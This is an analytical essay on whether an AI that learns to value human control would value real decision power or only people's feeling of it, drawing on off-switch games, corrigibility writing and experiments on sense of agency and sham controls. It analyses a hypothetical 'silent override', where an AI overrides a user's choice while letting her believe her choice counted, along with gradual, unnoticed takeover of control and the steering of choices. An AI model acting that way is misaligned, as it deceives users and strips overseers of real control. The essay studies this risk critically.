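# Felt control and actual control in a learned preference for autonomy

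## Why an AI would be taught to value human control, and the two things it could learn

Actual control is the degree to which what happens depends on a person's choices, so that a different choice would have led to a different result. Felt control is the person's experience of being the one who decides, or their belief that they are. The two usually go together in everyday life. Someone who turns up a thermostat and notices the room getting warmer has both. But an office worker who turns up a disconnected thermostat may be just as sure of having set the temperature, and that worker has felt control without actual control.

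The distinction between felt and actual control matters for AI systems that learn what people want from their words and actions, rather than pursuing a fixed goal set by a programmer. People seem to want a say in decisions that affect them, often even when somebody else would decide better. A system that learns from people may pick up this preference, and some researchers hope it will. But it could learn to value either real decision power or the feeling of having it, because the two coincide in most of the situations it learns from. A system that learned to value the feeling could satisfy people with a convincing illusion of control.

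No paper seems to address exactly this question. The nearest is *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), which asks whether what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling of causing events by one's own actions, is a reliable guide to control over the world. It warns that a powerful AI could learn to time the events it causes to fit people's actions, creating a "false sense of human control". The rest of the argument has to come from the psychology of control, the economics of what people give up to have control, and the theory of AI systems that learn from people. That theory includes a reason for an AI to defer to people even if it doesn't value human control. The reason has limits, which explain why someone would also want to teach the AI to value human control.

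### Deference from ignorance

The usual formal model of an AI that learns what someone wants is the assistance game, in which an AI pursues a human's objective without knowing what it is and learns it from the human's behaviour. In the version that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) set out, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows the parameter's value. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both earn more reward once the robot has found out what the human wants, so nobody has to program the robot to learn or instruct the human to teach. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer, in small grid worlds with tasks such as collecting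 lemons, whereas its own environment has about 10^400 possible goals.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the framework to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan, but it does not know the plan's exact value to the human, U. It can carry out the plan at once, which bypasses the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The human knows U and, if she is rational, allows the plan when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative.

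Suppose the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6. Waiting has an expected value of 8, because the human lets the good plan through and stops the bad one, so the robot gains 2 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, the gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where the plan is good (8 here) and the expected harm from cases where it is bad (2). With a rational human, the gain is never negative, and it is positive if the robot gives some probability to both kinds of case.

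This gain comes entirely from something the human knows and the robot does not. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. At full certainty the gain is zero, and any chance that the human decides wrongly makes waiting worse than acting. If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, a robot that is 80 per cent sure should still wait (7.0 against 6), but a robot that is 99 per cent sure should go ahead without her (9.8 against 8.9). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

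Designers could keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but this can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what it could infer, and raising the uncertainty further eventually increased deference but reduced usefulness. This tradeoff got worse as the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same problem: a robot that is too certain about a human it knows to be irrational has less reason to let her switch it off, while a robot that is too uncertain asks so much that it is of little use.

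### What happens when the AI knows more

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is an odd assumption for very capable systems. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops it. In one of its examples, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. Running matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system scores −1, while running new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5. If the assistant always asks before running anything, their expected score is at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they can expect 1.75, which is the best possible. The human in this game is perfectly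 rational and wants the same thing as the assistant, yet under the best policy the assistant sometimes runs code without asking her.

Garber and colleagues also proved that if the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer at no loss, and that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, they constructed games in which giving the human more information makes the AI defer less, and others in which giving the AI less information has the same effect. Part of the explanation is that a human who knows the AI's policy can infer something from the fact that it asked. Deference therefore need not decline steadily as an AI learns. But once the AI has learned all that the human could tell it, including what she wants, these models contain no further reason to leave the decision to her. People who debate assistance games call this end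 point "fully updated deference", the phrase in the title of *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*.

It is not obvious that anyone loses by this, because the human and the AI in these games get the highest possible joint payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may be incomplete, because even the function closest to what a person acts to maximise may not represent everything she prefers. They do not say what is missing, but a wish to make the decision herself is an obvious candidate.

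### The autonomy term

If an AI's objective directly valued human control, the AI could have a reason to leave decisions to people even after it was no longer ignorant. The autonomy term is the part of the learned objective that rewards human control, and its weight, w, sets how much that control counts relative to everything else.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both off-switch papers, has argued that an AI which learns human preferences properly would also learn something like a preference for human autonomy. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes principles for machines that serve human preferences, and he explained what the first of them implies in an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He said that people in the long run "do not want to be enfeebled", or to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own capabilities and autonomy, and a beneficial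 machine should respect that preference. His statement is compatible with people wanting autonomy for its own sake, and also with their wanting it as protection against humanity eventually becoming helpless.

Paul Christiano's post *Corrigibility* (2017) relies more on the overseer's preferences. "Corrigible" is the field's word for an AI that lets people correct it or turn it off. Christiano uses it broadly, for an AI that helps him stay informed, fix mistakes and "remain in effective control" of his resources. His proposed agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. When the overseer presses the off button, it turns off "because that's what the overseer prefers", so it would do so even if it already knew everything the overseer knew and learned nothing from the press. Christiano also gives a reason to distrust deference that is only a means to other goals. He thinks the AI's picture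 of a person's long-term values will inevitably be slightly wrong, which would give it a reason to resist her just when she tries to correct the error.

Christiano's phrase "effective control" plainly refers to actual control, but the signal such an agent might learn from is less clear. In his concrete example, human preferences enter as answers to questions of the form "how happy would you be if I did a?", and such an answer reports what a person would think. He argues that an overseer would object to a manipulative action and that a competent system can easily predict the objection. This is a fair reply if the question describes the action accurately, but it does not help if the system predicts how the person will feel afterwards, when she has not found out about the manipulation.

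Experiments give some reason to expect that an AI looking for a human preference for control would find one. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people worked alongside AI partners in a shared space. Other things being equal, they strongly preferred a partner whose behaviour they could set to one whose settings they could not see, and judged it more predictable and effective. Max Harms would go much further than adding autonomy as one term among several. According to Robert Wiblin's summary, Harms wants to train AI with deference to human control as its sole objective and no moral values beside it, arguing that any other goal gives the AI a motive to resist correction. No other term would then compete with the autonomy term or compensate for an error in what it rewards.

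A good deal of theory treats human control as a burden instead. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at every step between acting by itself and asking, while the human simultaneously chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. Her oversight can change what happens only if the agent asks. Otherwise, the action goes ahead even if she chose to oversee. The central theorem gives conditions under which an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off by doing so. One condition, the "ask-burden assumption", excludes humans who get some separate benefit from being asked more often.

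In their experiments, Overman and Bayati gave both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and for overseeing. In a grid world with lava on the shortest path, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the agent and the overseer settled on intervening 28.2 per cent of the time. The small penalties make practical sense because, as the lay summary of *The Oversight Game* points out, people stop giving useful answers to an AI that asks too often. But software played the human in these experiments, including the ones with language models, so they did not involve anyone's wish to decide for themselves.

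The ask-burden assumption excludes games in which the human has that wish but the agent's reward leaves it out. The guarantee holds again if the designer includes the wish in the reward that both players share, because the theorem applies to any fully shared reward. This amounts to adding an autonomy term, and the designer then has to decide what earns the reward: the agent asking, the human overseeing, the human feeling that she decided, or her decision changing what happens.

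### Felt control and actual control

Psychologists have long had to distinguish felt control from actual control. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) organizes more than 100 terms from the literature using two distinctions. The first is between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control, and the second is between the agents, means and ends of control. Actual control here means Skinner's objective control. Felt control covers both subjective control and experiences of control, because an AI that aimed at either could miss objective control in much the same way.

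A person has actual control if their choice makes a difference to the outcome. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, built scenarios on this idea for almost 500 undergraduates, who picked one of several options in the hope of getting a short period of time. In some scenarios the options led to different periods, which the students did not know. In others every option led to the same period, so the students could choose freely but had no control over the result. Perceived control depends on what a person believes. The reference entry *Control, Perceived* divides it into the belief that an outcome is controllable and the belief that one has the skill to bring it about, and a person can hold both beliefs and be wrong.

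*Control Without Control* (2026) shows that feeling in control can be only loosely tied to making a definite choice. In two studies of assistive robots that adapted to their users without direct commands, most of the relevant answers (11 of 15 in one study and 13 of 15 in the other) described feeling in control when the robot appeared to respond to the user. "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions," said one participant. That may have been true, but the remark is evidence only of felt control. Testing for actual control would require a trial in which the participant reacted differently.

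The definition of actual control needs two more qualifications. First, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), control is relative to who has it and at what level, so a person may control a single choice without influencing which choices come up. Second, an AI can undermine control by influencing the person instead of the result. The definition in Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), one of several formal accounts of control, therefore requires an AI both to follow a human overseer's instructions and to avoid influencing the overseer inappropriately.

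### Ana's button

A small example makes the difference countable. Each day Ana presses L or R. One of the two options is better for her, by her own standards, and her press picks it on 70 per cent of days. The AI sees her press before it acts, does nothing to influence it, and always knows which option is better. The outcome is worth 1 on a day when the AI carries out the better option and 0 otherwise. Ana cannot see for herself which option the AI carried out. The AI's objective is

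outcome + w × control, with w = 0.5,

and it can follow one of three policies. The figures are daily averages.

| Policy | What the AI does | Outcome | Actual control | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | Carries out whatever Ana pressed | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Open override | Carries out the better option and tells her so | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent override | Carries out the better option and lets her believe that it carried out her press | 1 | 0 | 1 |

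Under either kind of override, Ana still gets the option she pressed on 70 per cent of days, because she pressed the better one on those days. But her actual control is 0, because the AI would have done the same thing if she had pressed the other button.

Without an autonomy term, the AI should override her, since 1 is more than 0.7. Her press gives the AI no information it lacks, and Garber and colleagues found that an AI never needs to defer in that case. If the autonomy term rewards actual control with a weight of 0.5, obeying scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2 and open override scores 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0, so the AI should obey. Obeying beats open override for any weight w above 0.3, because 0.7 + w is then greater than 1.

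That 0.3 is what the AI loses per day, on average, by obeying Ana, because on three days in ten it knowingly carries out the worse option. The loss depends on how much better the AI is than Ana at choosing. If the AI were right on only 60 per cent of days and had to follow either its own pick or hers, it would do better to follow hers even with no autonomy term. If it were right on 80 per cent of days, it would need a weight above 0.1 to follow her, and the required weight rises to 0.3 as the AI becomes infallible. The loss also grows with the stakes. If the better option were worth 10 instead of 1, the AI would lose 3 a day by obeying, and a weight of 0.5 would no longer protect Ana's choice. An autonomy term therefore discourages the AI from overriding people but doesn't rule it out, so anyone who wants some decisions to stay with people however large the loss needs a stricter rule.

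These results hold for a term that rewards actual control; if the same term rewards felt control, silent override beats obeying at any weight.

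## How the feeling of control arises and when it is wrong

Silent override works only if Ana keeps believing that her presses count. Whether a real person would keep believing this depends on where the feeling of control comes from, and psychologists have two main accounts. According to the first, people feel in control when events match what their own movements led them to expect. According to the second, they infer control from the circumstances, above all from whether things went well. Experiments support both accounts, and either process can make people feel in control when they have little or no actual control.

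### Comparing the result with the prediction

According to the comparator model, whenever the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will see, hear and feel. It then compares this prediction with the sensations that arrive a moment later. If they match, the person feels that she caused what happened. A mismatch weakens the feeling, and a large enough mismatch removes it.

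The check can go wrong in both directions, as Sato and Yasuda (2005) showed in *Illusion of Sense of Self-Agency*. When people's own actions produced a tone at an unpredictable moment or pitch, they felt less strongly that they had produced it. In a second experiment, people felt that they had produced a tone that came from elsewhere. In *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own*, participants moved a cursor with a mouse while watching another person make similar movements. They could attribute agency to that person even though they knew they were moving the cursor themselves.

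These errors are possible because the comparator registers only whether the result matches the action, while actual control also depends on what would have happened after a different action. Someone who varies her actions and sees each result immediately will usually find out if her actions have no effect. But if some other process reliably produces the result she expects, she can feel in control as long as she never tries anything else.

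### Inferring control from success

People sometimes feel control over movements they don't make. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) had people stand still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and made a series of arm movements. Participants who heard each instruction before the helper carried it out reported some control over the helper's hands. Their brains had sent no motor command, so the comparator had no prediction to compare with what they saw.

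On the inferential account, people conclude from the evidence that they caused an event. According to Sato's *Both motor prediction and conceptual congruency between preview and action-effect*, they do so when a thought of the action comes first, the action fits the thought, and no other cause stands out. According to the paper's title, both motor prediction and this kind of fit contribute to explicit judgements of agency.

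When a task has a goal, people seem to treat success as important evidence of control, because someone in control would do well. This is a sensible guess, but success can have other causes. Metcalfe and Greene (2007) had people play a computer game in which they moved a box along a track to catch Xs and avoid Os. In some rounds the game counted an X as caught when the box had only come near it. Players who scored better because of this rule still felt more in control.

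Jochumsen, Hougaard and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Performance Accommodation Mechanisms in Online BCI for Stroke Rehabilitation*, tested a fishing game that people play through a brain–computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands. The game could help by boosting the effect of successful attempts, softening the effect of failed ones, or overriding the player's input. *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game* (2025) gives the control ratings of 19 stroke patients on a seven-point scale. In a statistical model of these ratings, overriding the input raised perceived control by 0.76 points, while boosting successes lowered it by 2.69, even though overriding replaces what the player did and boosting only builds on it. The patients' ratings mostly followed the number of fish they reeled in, at 0.61 points per fish, and positive feedback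 was rarest in the version that boosted successes.

The feeling of control can also change before an action or well after it. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, review evidence that people feel more agency when they have more options and when choosing is easy. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency in a continuous action task* describes how learning how an action turned out changes how much control people feel they had over it.

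Cue integration theory combines the two accounts. It holds that people use both kinds of evidence and give more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. Suppose the comparator's evidence puts someone's control at 0.5 and the evidence from success puts it at 0.9. She will rate her control at 0.58 if she gives the comparator four times as much weight as success, and at 0.82 if the weights are reversed. The theory therefore predicts that success matters most when people have trouble telling which movement followed from which command.

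### Help that people take for their own control

Wen, Yamashita and Asama tested this prediction in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (2015) by putting the two kinds of evidence in conflict. They asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square in one corner of a screen as quickly as possible. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and each student did 20 trials at each delay. In half of the trials, the computer carried out every press. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the computer ignored any press that would have turned it away. The researchers warned the students that the dot would sometimes lag or be out of their control, but did not mention the help. After each trial, the students rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

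Ratings were no different with help than without it at a delay of 100 milliseconds, and they were higher with help at 400 and 700 milliseconds. Yet the computer's help involved ignoring an average of 31.5 per cent of presses at the shortest delay, 43.5 per cent at the middle one and 50.4 per cent at the longest. If people simply compared their presses with the dot's movements, these failed presses should have lowered their ratings. Only one of the 17 students noticed that the dot often failed to respond when it was heading for the target.

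The ratings rose only where the help improved performance. At 100 milliseconds the students were about as fast without help, but at the longer delays the help made them faster. In a statistical model, Wen and colleagues found no direct effect of help on felt control, only an indirect effect through performance. They did not vary performance independently of the help, so the model cannot prove that better performance caused the higher ratings. The comparator also mattered. With help at 400 milliseconds, the students did at least as well as they had without help at 100 milliseconds, but they felt less in control.

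A follow-up suggests that success can change what people perceive as well as how they rate it. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* (2017), the same three researchers asked people whether the dot's response was delayed. People noticed a 480-millisecond delay less often when the computer ignored their mistakes, which made up about 32 per cent of their presses. A second experiment had no target, and the computer ignored 32 per cent of presses at random. People reported more delay when some of their presses were ignored, even in trials with no delay. Ignoring about the same share of presses therefore had opposite effects, depending on whether it helped people reach a goal.

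Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017), in *Sense of Agency in Continuous Action*, found the same effect even in people who knew that the computer was assisting them. Telling someone that help exists therefore may not stop her from treating the resulting success as a sign of her own control. She may also know that a system sometimes helps without knowing when it is doing so.

Wen and colleagues put the students' loss of actual control at about 42 per cent, the average share of presses that the computer ignored. But that figure measures how often the computer overruled the students, not how much control they lost. A student who never tried to turn away from the target would have had no presses ignored, but she still could not have turned away once the dot was heading roughly towards it. The students did keep some actual control, because a press towards the target turned the dot. Ana has none under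 silent override, even though the AI goes against her press on only 30 per cent of days.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, came closer to measuring the loss directly. They had 60 people, 30 in each of two experiments, use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target. The computer reduced the distance between cursor and target by a fixed percentage. If a is the level of automation,

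displayed position = target + (1 − a) × (joystick position − target).

Moving the joystick further to one side therefore shifts the cursor by the full amount when a is 0, by a tenth of that amount when a is 0.9, and not at all when a is 1. By this measure, 90 per cent automation leaves the user with a tenth of the actual control.

People felt more in control at 33 per cent automation than with none. At 66, 80, 85 and 90 per cent, their ratings did not differ significantly from those with no automation. They felt less in control only at 95 per cent and at full automation. A non-significant difference in a group of 30 does not prove that the feeling of control was unchanged, but the feeling clearly did not fall in proportion to actual control. Ueda and colleagues conclude that leaving operators "a little contribution to control" may be enough to maintain their sense of agency while improving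 performance as much as possible.

The setup made the automation hard to notice. The cursor stayed invisible for the first five seconds of each trial, which hid its first unnatural movements, and it disappeared again if participants stopped moving it for more than a second. Participants never saw where the cursor would have gone without help. They could tell they were tracking well but had little evidence of how much of this was their own doing.

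If these results carry over to Ana, she may feel more in control when the AI silently overrides her than when it obeys her. In the example, she feels equally in control under both policies. But she has seven good days in ten when the AI obeys and ten in ten when it silently overrides her. If she can tell how well her days go, she may take the extra good days as evidence that her presses work.

### Help that makes people feel less in control

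Other experiments have found the opposite. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm blended the person's command with the robot's own:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command.

At α = 0 the person steered alone, and at α = 1 the robot chose the direction. In nearly all cases the joystick still set the speed, so the arm moved only when the person was using the joystick. After a trial, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

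Agency scores fell as α rose on all four statements, including a negatively worded one that the researchers scored in reverse. The fall seemed to come mostly at middle values of α, with less difference among very low or among very high values. The arm also took shorter paths at higher α, so people tended to feel least in control when the arm was most efficient. The correlation between path length and felt control was 0.52, but some trials with high α had both a nearly optimal path and a rating above neutral.

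Ueda and colleagues describe a similar result from a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues (2012). Participants had to avoid a collision by choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. The more of these steps the system took over, the less strongly participants felt that they had performed the manoeuvre.

*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports that computer-mouse assistance can preserve or reduce the feeling of control, depending on how much help it gives. Coyle and colleagues measured this feeling indirectly, using people's tendency to perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is. This shortening persisted with mild help in pointing at a target but decreased significantly with medium and high levels of help. Participants knew that the level of help varied, so the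 result fits Inoue and colleagues' finding that knowledge of assistance does not by itself remove felt control.

The robot arm probably differs from the dot partly because people could see the arm move in a different direction from the joystick, with no added delay to make the two movements harder to connect. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the two directions and found larger angles in trials with low agency ratings. In the dot experiment, a long delay and rapid presses made it hard to match any one press to any one turn.

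Another reason is that the dot task was hard at the longer delays, and the help visibly improved the result. People had practised with the robot arm beforehand, and help that only shortened its path may have given them little new evidence of success. The computer in the dot task blocked only mistakes, so the dot often moved more as the person intended even though the computer ignored some of her presses. The robot, however, altered good commands along with bad ones. The questions may also matter, because Collier and colleagues asked whether people had caused the arm's movement, which draws attention to the movement rather than the result.

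None of these experiments varied all of these factors together, so the explanation is partly conjecture. The best evidence for it comes from the dot experiment, where the same people received the same kind of help at different delays. The help raised their ratings only when the delay was long and the task was difficult.

Feeling less in control did not lead most people to turn the robot's help off. In a second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for setting α. In about 20 per cent of trials the average setting was around 1, and in under 5 per cent it was 0. In over half it was at or near 0.5, where the dial started, so many people may have left the dial alone.

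### How much people fail to notice

Collier and colleagues also tested how large a change in α people can detect. After each pair of grasping tasks, participants said which task had involved more help, or whether the help had been equal. When the two values of α differed by 0.1, most said the help had been equal. When they differed by 0.2 or more, more people answered correctly than incorrectly. The threshold therefore seems to lie between 0.1 and 0.2, though each participant judged each size of difference only once.

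A robot could apparently take over about a tenth of the command without most people noticing. It may be able to take over more, because people see how far the arm strays from the direction they chose, not α itself. Suppose a person pushes straight ahead and the robot's command is at right angles to that, at the same speed. An α of 0.1 bends the path by about 6 degrees, and an α of 0.2 bends it by 14 degrees. But if the robot's command is only 20 degrees from the person's, an α of 0.5 bends the path by just 10 degrees, so the path bends less when the robot supplies half of the command than it did when the robot supplied a fifth.

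An assistant that predicts people well can take over more before anyone notices. If it perfectly predicted what someone was about to do, it could ignore her completely. She would then have no actual control, but she would see no disagreement until she changed her mind.

The participants with the robot arm were also unusually well placed to notice the help, because they knew about it, had practised with it, and were comparing one task with the next. People who are not looking for help may miss much more of it, as all but one of the students with the dot did. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on how well they separate their own ability from outside help. They judged their ability more accurately when the help was delayed or when they had to choose to use it. Help that comes immediately and unasked is probably easier to mistake for one's own work.

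The test also measured only differences between consecutive tasks. A system that raised α by 0.1 at a time might reach a high level without any single step being noticeable. Collier and colleagues did not test such gradual changes. The ratings they collected suggest that people would feel less in control by the end, but might be unable to say when the change happened.

None of these thresholds applies directly to Ana, who makes one clear choice a day. If she could see which option the AI carried out, she would probably notice the first override through the comparator alone, but the example hides the AI's action from her. Many real decisions fall between these two cases, because people can see the result of a choice but not whether the choice produced it.

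### Sham controls and steered choices

In the experiments described so far, people usually had some actual control. In *Reduction of Stress in Humans Through Nonveridical Perceived Control of Aversive Stimulation*, Geer, Davison and Gatchel (1970) studied people who had none. They gave 40 students a series of six-second electric shocks and asked them to press a switch as each shock began. They then told half of the students that reacting fast enough would shorten the next shocks, and told the others only that the next shocks would be shorter. Everyone then received three-second shocks, however fast they reacted. The students who believed their reactions mattered showed fewer signs of stress in the electrical conductance of their skin.

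This is a pure case of sham control. Both groups pressed the same switch and received shocks of the same length, and they differed only in whether they believed that reacting faster shortened the shocks. The students who believed this could not easily have discovered the truth, because they would have had to react slowly on purpose and risk a longer shock.

For *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) built an experimental social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts people saw. Some of the settings worked and others behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random. People can therefore keep believing that a sham control works after some apparent failures, because they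 may conclude that they used it badly.

The main measure in that study was satisfaction with the feed, which is not quite the same as felt control. People also find it hard to tell whether a setting has changed a feed that they have never seen in any other form. Vaccaro and colleagues found that using the controls on real social media platforms had little effect on people's satisfaction, so adding a setting does not always increase it.

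Magicians let people choose but influence what they choose. In *Influencing Choice Without Awareness*, Olson and colleagues (2015) had a magician flip through a deck of cards and ask people to choose one. They chose the card he wanted 98 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent noticed his influence. A second study tested whether showing one card for longer than the rest in a rapid series on a computer would influence people's choices.

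The comparator would detect no mismatch here, because people got the card they chose. A test that only checked whether a different choice would have led to a different card would also miss the magician's influence, which came before the choice. An AI that steered Ana towards the better button and then obeyed every press would follow her instructions, but it would fail Carey and Everitt's definition of human control because of how it had influenced her.

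### What felt control does for people

If felt control brings benefits by itself, someone might have a good reason to provide it even without actual control. The shock experiment is fairly strong evidence that believing one has control reduced stress over a short laboratory session, because the groups differed only in that belief. It does not show whether a lasting illusion would improve anyone's health, or how people would react when they discovered it.

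Felt control may also help people to learn and act. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* describes learned helplessness, in which experiencing a lack of control makes people do worse in later learning tasks. It also cites studies in which people improved more at a motor skill when they could choose the order of their training tasks. These people did control the order, though, so the studies can't separate the effect of feeling in control from the effect of being in control. The finding is also uncertain, because a 2022 meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues judged the research on learners who control their own practice to be underpowered and biased.

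People who supervise automated systems are often slow to notice faults and take over. Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a weakened sense of agency is part of the reason, and write that illusions of control are "commonplace" when people work with such systems. They see an ethical problem in creating these illusions, but think it has to be weighed against benefits such as keeping operators engaged. Engagement is only useful, however, if the operators' controls work. Otherwise, they may spot a fault sooner and still be unable to correct it.

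The best-known evidence on health comes from nursing homes. In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) compared residents on two floors of one home. On one floor, a talk from the administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for their own lives, and residents could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the other floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents. Staff gave them plants, which the nurses watered, and told them which night they would see the film. Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more active and reported being happier. Eighteen months after the experiment, 7 of the 47 residents in this group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other.

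These striking figures are weak evidence. The experimenters assigned whole floors to each treatment, so any other difference between the two floors could have affected the results. The difference in deaths could also be due to chance (p is about 0.09 on these figures), and the journal later corrected the original report, which had overstated the difference's statistical significance. More importantly, the study doesn't separate felt control from actual control, because the residents' choices were real. Langer and Rodin did not find a clear difference in how much control the two groups said they had, partly because some residents did not understand the question. If the treatment worked, the cause could have been the choices, the activity, the attention or the feeling of control.

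*Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (Schulz and Hanusa, 1978) followed up a study in which students visited residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, some only knew about them in advance, some received them at random, and some had no visits. At first, the residents who controlled the visits did better than those who received them at random or not at all, but no better than those who could only predict them. Predictability may therefore have accounted for the whole benefit. Two to three and a half years later, the benefits had disappeared. The residents who had controlled or predicted their visits had declined after the study ended, while the other two groups had stayed roughly stable.

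## What people value when they pay for control

The experiments on shocks and nursing homes measured how control affects people, not how much they want it. Someone may feel calmer holding a switch and still be glad to let somebody else decide. Economists measure what people will give up to keep a decision for themselves. Their results give a rough idea of how large w, the weight on the autonomy term, would have to be to match what people want, but are much less informative about whether people value actual or felt control.

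### Separating the decision from its usefulness

Most people have a practical reason to keep a decision for themselves, because they expect to choose better than someone else would or want a different result. To find out whether they also value making the decision for its own sake, an experimenter has to subtract this practical value. Bartling, Fehr and Herz did this in a two-part experiment in Zurich, reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013).

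In the first part, a "principal" and an "agent" both plan a risky project. The project has two versions. One usually pays the principal more, and the other usually pays the agent more. Whoever decides picks the version and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success. Higher effort costs that person more. The principal starts with the right to decide and sets a minimum effort for the agent. If the agent's planned effort reaches her minimum, he decides and pays for the effort. Otherwise, she decides and pays. Neither knows the other's number when choosing their own.

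The principal does best to set the minimum at the point where she is indifferent to who decides. Suppose this point is 40. If she demands 60 and the agent has planned 50, she keeps a decision she would rather have handed over. If she demands 20 and he has planned 30, she hands over a decision she would rather have kept.

One of the ten games in the experiment pays the principal 220 points if her version succeeds, 190 if the agent's version succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of E costs E²/100 points. A principal who cares only about her average payoff should plan an effort of 60, which gives her

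0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136.

She should then delegate the decision if the agent's effort is at least 40, because delegating at 40 gives her an average of 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points, the same as keeping the decision. If she instead requires an effort of at least 60, she is only just willing to delegate when it would give her an average of 154 points. She seems to want 18 extra points to compensate for losing the decision.

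This calculation assumes that she judges gambles by their average payoff, and many people don't. So in the second part of the experiment, the principals valued the gambles directly. Each principal's choices in a game implied one gamble if she kept the decision and another if she delegated it at her minimum. The researchers showed her all 20 gambles in random order, without saying they came from her choices, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. If she cared only about the payoffs, she should have given both gambles in a pair the same value, since she had been indifferent between them in the first part. A higher value for the delegation gamble means keeping the decision was worth something to her beyond the money. Since the same person valued both gambles, her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player's payoff should affect both parts alike.

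The 69 principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7 per cent more than the control gambles on average. The difference was positive for 83 per cent of them and negative for 16 per cent, and the average was positive in all ten games. Measured by the gambles' average payoffs, the difference was only 7.1 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 36 principals and different payoffs, the difference in valuation was 14.2 per cent.

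A principal who misunderstood the game and demanded too much effort would also seem to value control. Bartling and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing principals the consequences of both outcomes side by side and letting them revise their choices. The minimum effort that principals demanded also varied across the games roughly as the payoffs predicted. Principals' loss aversion, measured in a separate test, was unrelated to the premium they placed on control, so reluctance to give up something they already had probably does not explain much of that premium.

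### What the premium is for

People might pay to keep a decision because they enjoy power over others, because they dislike others having power over them, or because they want to carry out their own plans. Bartling and colleagues could not separate these motives, but found that the premium was higher when the two players' interests were better aligned. This is some evidence against the idea that people were paying to get their way against an opponent.

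Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent. One was a person, as before. Another was a computer program that chose its effort at random, with no other person involved. The third was the same program acting for a person who made no decisions but received the agent's payoff. A principal facing the program alone cannot be seeking power over another person or independence from one. The researchers attributed any remaining premium to self-reliance, defined as a desire to implement one's own decision, and estimated the other two motives by subtraction.

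| Motive | Comparison | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Premium with the program alone | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | Extra premium when the program acts for a passive person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | Extra premium when that person decides instead of the program | −1.1 | −12.1 |

The figures are in experimental points. Only self-reliance clearly differed from zero. The negative figures for Japan were significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weak evidence that people there disliked power or independence. Each comparison used groups of about 40 to 60 principals, so the study could have missed modest effects of either motive.

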